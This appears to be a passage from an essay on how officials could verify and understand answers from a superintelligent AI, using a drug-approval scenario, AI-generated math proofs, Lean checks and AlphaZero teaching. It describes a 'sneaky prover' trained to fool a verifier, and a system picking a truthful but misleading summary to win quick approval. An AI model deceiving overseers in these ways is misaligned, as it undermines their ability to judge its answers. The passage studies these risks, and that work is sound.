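None of the five covers an effect that first appears in year fifteen and has left no trace in any record. The ministry could ask the system what early sign such an effect would leave in blood or tissue and have a laboratory look for it. If the laboratory found the sign, the ministry would have evidence of danger that didn't depend on trusting the system. If the laboratory found nothing, the drug might be safe, or the system might have named the wrong sign.

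## Understanding the answer

If the checks go well, the ministry may have good reason to believe the system's answer is correct. But it may not know why the answer is correct, or be able to use the reasons for anything else.

Suppose the system says the drug is safe, and every check supports this. If the officials also learn that the drug is safe because the liver breaks it down within hours, they can see that people with failing livers might be an exception, even though nobody asked about them. The ministry's scientists might go further and use the explanation to set a dose for children, or to spot a similar drug that the liver would clear too slowly.

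People can know that something is true without knowing why, and they can follow an explanation without being able to use it. A sailor with a tide table knows when the water will be high but may have no idea why. A student can follow every line of a proof in a lecture and still fail the exercise that evening. People can also use something without knowing why it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain.

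### Hundreds of proofs that few people can follow

Mathematics is the clearest current case, because a computer can confirm a proof that no person has understood. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced largely by a model it had not released. The manuscripts claim progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

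One of the claimed results concerns the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. It doesn't prove the hypothesis, but according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a human who had done it would get an instant Fields Medal.

Many of the manuscripts come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites OpenAI's repository as showing that about 42 per cent of the main results have such a proof. An OpenAI representative said that the company released about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

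The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. The company also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that none of the withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects errors, possibly serious, and worries most about the results without Lean proofs.

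Even correct papers may be of little use to readers. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it straight in the bin. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told reporters that some of the texts were AI slop, and that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. But Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, found that the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work.

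### What the computer has checked

A Lean proof starts from a formal statement of the theorem. If Lean accepts a proof that contains no extra axioms or placeholders for missing steps, the formal statement follows from the usual axioms. This is stronger evidence than a referee's opinion, and it can save a lot of reading. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes an earlier 249-page OpenAI release of ten results, each with a formal proof. Someone who trusts Lean can confirm those results by reading the formal statements and the definitions they rely on.

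However, Lean doesn't check the paper that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how the two can come apart. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that

x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof claims that the expression equals (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this gives −1, while the expression itself gives 1, so the claim is false. They asked the model to put the argument into Lean. It worked out the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. A user who only saw that Lean had accepted it might conclude that the original argument was sound.

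Something similar happened with a much more important proof. In September 2026, OpenAI published a paper claiming that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. A Lean proof accompanied it. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found differences. In one place, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, whereas the Lean code proves a weaker bound that needs five. In another, both the bound and the argument for it differ.

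Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Mathematicians therefore have good evidence that the theorem is true, but they are studying the paper to learn why it is true, and the paper may describe a proof that no computer has checked.

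Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program could resolve the ambiguities in every possible mathematical text. The result concerns the hardest cases, so it doesn't prevent people from carefully checking a particular translation.

A correct proof can also establish less than people wanted to know. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics. A committee of five physicists kept the 1,147-page manuscript private while examining it, then released the Lean code and later the manuscript. Peter Woit of Columbia University argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the result does not solve the existence half of the prize problem OpenAI linked it to. The official description of the problem excludes proofs that show only that some limiting theory exists, without establishing its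 properties, and Woit says OpenAI's proof does only that. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, he adds that the committee's assessments of this result mainly confirm that the Lean code matches the written claims.

Woit is a harsh critic of the whole announcement, and the committee has affirmed the result. But his objection could hold even if the proof is correct. The problem would be the same as with the Erdős solutions that relied on a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended.

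### Waiting for people to catch up

Mathematicians have disagreed sharply about the October release. Michael Douglas of Harvard said it began a new era, while the Association for Human Mathematics asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians, which has not endorsed the findings. The group called the release the start of a process and said that people still need time to understand the work and fit it into what they already know, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026).

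Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* describes a worry that mathematicians won't be able to build on results if they don't know how the model reached them. This may be too pessimistic, since within hours of the Yang–Mills code's release, other groups were using AI agents to produce their own explanatory documents from it. A checked proof gives people something fixed to compare an explanation with, so it makes sense to get the proof first and ask for explanations afterwards.

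The ministry can't work in that order, because nobody can write a Lean proof that a drug is safe. Its officials would have to use the explanation both to decide whether to believe the drug is safe and to learn why it is.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The manuscripts are hard to read partly because they are badly written. A superintelligence might also rely on ideas that people have never had, and better writing might not be enough to convey them.

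The best evidence on whether people can learn such ideas comes from chess. AlphaZero is a program that became far better than any human by playing against itself, without seeing a single human game. It nevertheless arrived at many familiar ideas, which the researchers behind *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found encoded in its network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for unfamiliar ones and taught them to four grandmasters. Their preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes the method:

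1. **Find where AlphaZero learned something late.** They took positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero, one clearly better than the other, preferred different moves.
2. **Extract a concept.** For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had considered. They searched for a small set of weights on its activations that would score the chosen line at least as high as the others at every step. They treated those weights as a concept.
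3. **Test whether it can be taught.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves for the concept and trained it on examples. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
4. **Test whether it is new.** They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games. This removed another 27.1 per cent of those remaining.

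Fewer than one in 50 candidate concepts survived. The researchers describe some of these in words, such as playing for space while behind in material, but they taught the grandmasters only through examples. Each grandmaster attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

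| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct on the new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four improved, but each solved few puzzles. The percentages fit 12 puzzles per test for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, so the fourth player's gain was a single puzzle. Together, the four went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the gain may come from practice or from easier puzzles.

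The players' comments are as informative as their scores. One player missed AlphaZero's plan in all four puzzles for a concept and later found it in two of four new ones. The concept involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one line, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a long-term advantage, which chess players learn to avoid. Another player found AlphaZero's move before any teaching and called its plan convincing, but then rejected AlphaZero's move in a new puzzle on the same theme. Schut and colleagues also noticed that players often mentioned the right move in their notes but chose a different one. Apparently the players saw the idea but didn't trust it enough to use it.

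The study shows that people can learn at least some concepts that a machine discovered without them. It provides little evidence about the concepts that the teaching test removed, some of which may have applied to only one position. The pupils were also among the best chess players in the world, and they could find out immediately what AlphaZero would have played.

The ministry could try something similar by having toxicologists study pairs of molecules that the system rates very differently, then testing the toxicologists on new pairs. A new word for the concept might help them discuss it. But a laboratory would have to confirm the ratings, or the toxicologists might only learn to reproduce the system's mistakes.

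### Training a system to be easy to check

Developers can also train a system to explain itself more clearly. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on school maths problems. Training a model only to get the right answer had made its solutions harder to follow, so they added a weaker reader:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
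2. A larger model, the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles. The helpful prover earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the sneaky prover for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. The verifier trains again on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, and the cycle repeats.

As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although no person took part in the training, and worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The helpful prover was less accurate than a model trained only to get the right answer.

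Later work has found similar drawbacks. For example, R1 performed slightly worse when DeepSeek rewarded it for keeping its reasoning in one language. These drawbacks seem acceptable for a question as important as the ministry's.

Nobody has shown that this works at the frontier of research. Two years after the prover-verifier experiment, OpenAI was still publishing proofs that experts could not follow. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the company's commitment to improve the exposition in future releases. The method also needs problems with known answers to train the verifier, and a verifier trained on old drugs might accept a bad explanation of a new one. Even a solution that is easy to check can leave its reader without insight. An official could confirm a thousand small steps in a drug's safety argument without understanding why the drug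 is safe.

### What a short explanation leaves out

If the full reasons for an answer would take a lifetime to read, any explanation that an official can finish reading must leave most of them out, and the system decides which ones to omit.

Suppose a billion people take the drug. One per cent of them carry a gene that gives them a one in 100 chance of a fatal reaction, and everyone else has a one in 100,000 chance. About 100,000 carriers and 9,900 others will die. The system could truthfully summarise this in either of two ways:

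- About one taker in 9,100 will die from the drug.
- Keeping the drug from people with a certain gene would prevent about nine in ten of the deaths it causes.

The summaries are about equally long, but only the second gives the ministry a reason to test patients for the gene. A system could choose the first to get quick approval, without saying anything false. It might also choose the first without that motive, because that summary sounds like a direct answer to the question.

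The mathematical release involved a similar choice, though people made it. OpenAI published abridged accounts of the model's reasoning for ten families of results out of 372. Sutherland has asked the company to also publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders have a harder time judging what the model can do.

The ministry could ask which omitted fact would be most likely to change its decision. Officials could also pick sentences from the explanation at random, have each expanded into a page, and then do the same with sentences from those pages. A second system could compare the summary with the full reasoning and point out what is missing, as an opponent would in a debate. These measures would catch many careless omissions, but they would be less effective against a system that had left the dangerous fact out of the full reasoning too.

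### Explanations that convince people

An explanation can persuade people without being correct. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A persuasive argument may still be sound, and asking for a donation is different from explaining a drug. But the result makes it risky to treat the feeling of having understood an explanation as evidence that it is correct.

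A made-up example shows why. Suppose a human adviser's explanations convince the officials 80 per cent of the time when her answer is right and 20 per cent when it is wrong. If the officials start out thinking an answer is as likely to be right as wrong, being convinced should raise their confidence to 80 per cent. A far more persuasive system might convince them 95 per cent of the time when it is right and 90 per cent when it is wrong. Being convinced should then raise their confidence only to about 51 per cent, even though they would feel surer than ever.

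Bad writing can also lead people to dismiss correct results. Bauerschmidt would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts unread if they had come from a stranger, but Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct. The mathematician writing in Information Age asked ChatGPT about the papers, and it called at least one of the high-profile results a serious hallucination. Whether or not ChatGPT is right, someone still has to check the proof.

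The ministry should therefore try to separate the two jobs. One group of officials could decide whether to believe the answer, using laboratory results and other checks that don't depend on how well the system argues. Another could read the explanation to learn how to use the drug. The separation would be incomplete because someone has to read the explanation to find out which claims to test in the laboratory.

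### Relying on experts

People already rely on experts they can't follow. Most patients could not check their surgeon's reasoning, and most mathematicians could not check a proof in a distant field. If relying on them is reasonable, it may seem unfair to demand more of a superintelligence.

The comparison shows that the person who acts on an answer need not understand it. But trust in experts depends on arrangements that might not exist for a superintelligence. The most important is that other experts can follow the reasoning and are free to object. When Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, hardly anyone could read it, but one of the few who could found a serious gap. Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired it the following year. The public had good reason to believe the final proof without reading it. A superintelligence would have no human peers, and other AIs might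 share its mistakes or motives.

Experts also have track records that include their failures. A hospital can count how many of a surgeon's patients recover and how many don't. The system could build a similar record on short-term forecasts, but it would have none on effects that take fifteen years to appear.

A doctor who lies about a drug can lose her licence, and a company that lies can lose a lawsuit. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of proofs whose arguments its model had generated. This is useful because it gives someone with something to lose a reason to check the proofs. It works only as long as the people who take responsibility can do the checking, and a court could not punish a singleton.

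Finally, human experts are limited in ways that protect everyone else. A dishonest pharmacologist has colleagues with different interests, can't fabricate a consistent story about every measurement, and is about as persuasive as other people. If only one pharmacologist could read a drug's trial data, no ministry would license the drug for a billion people on her word, however impressive her earlier work.
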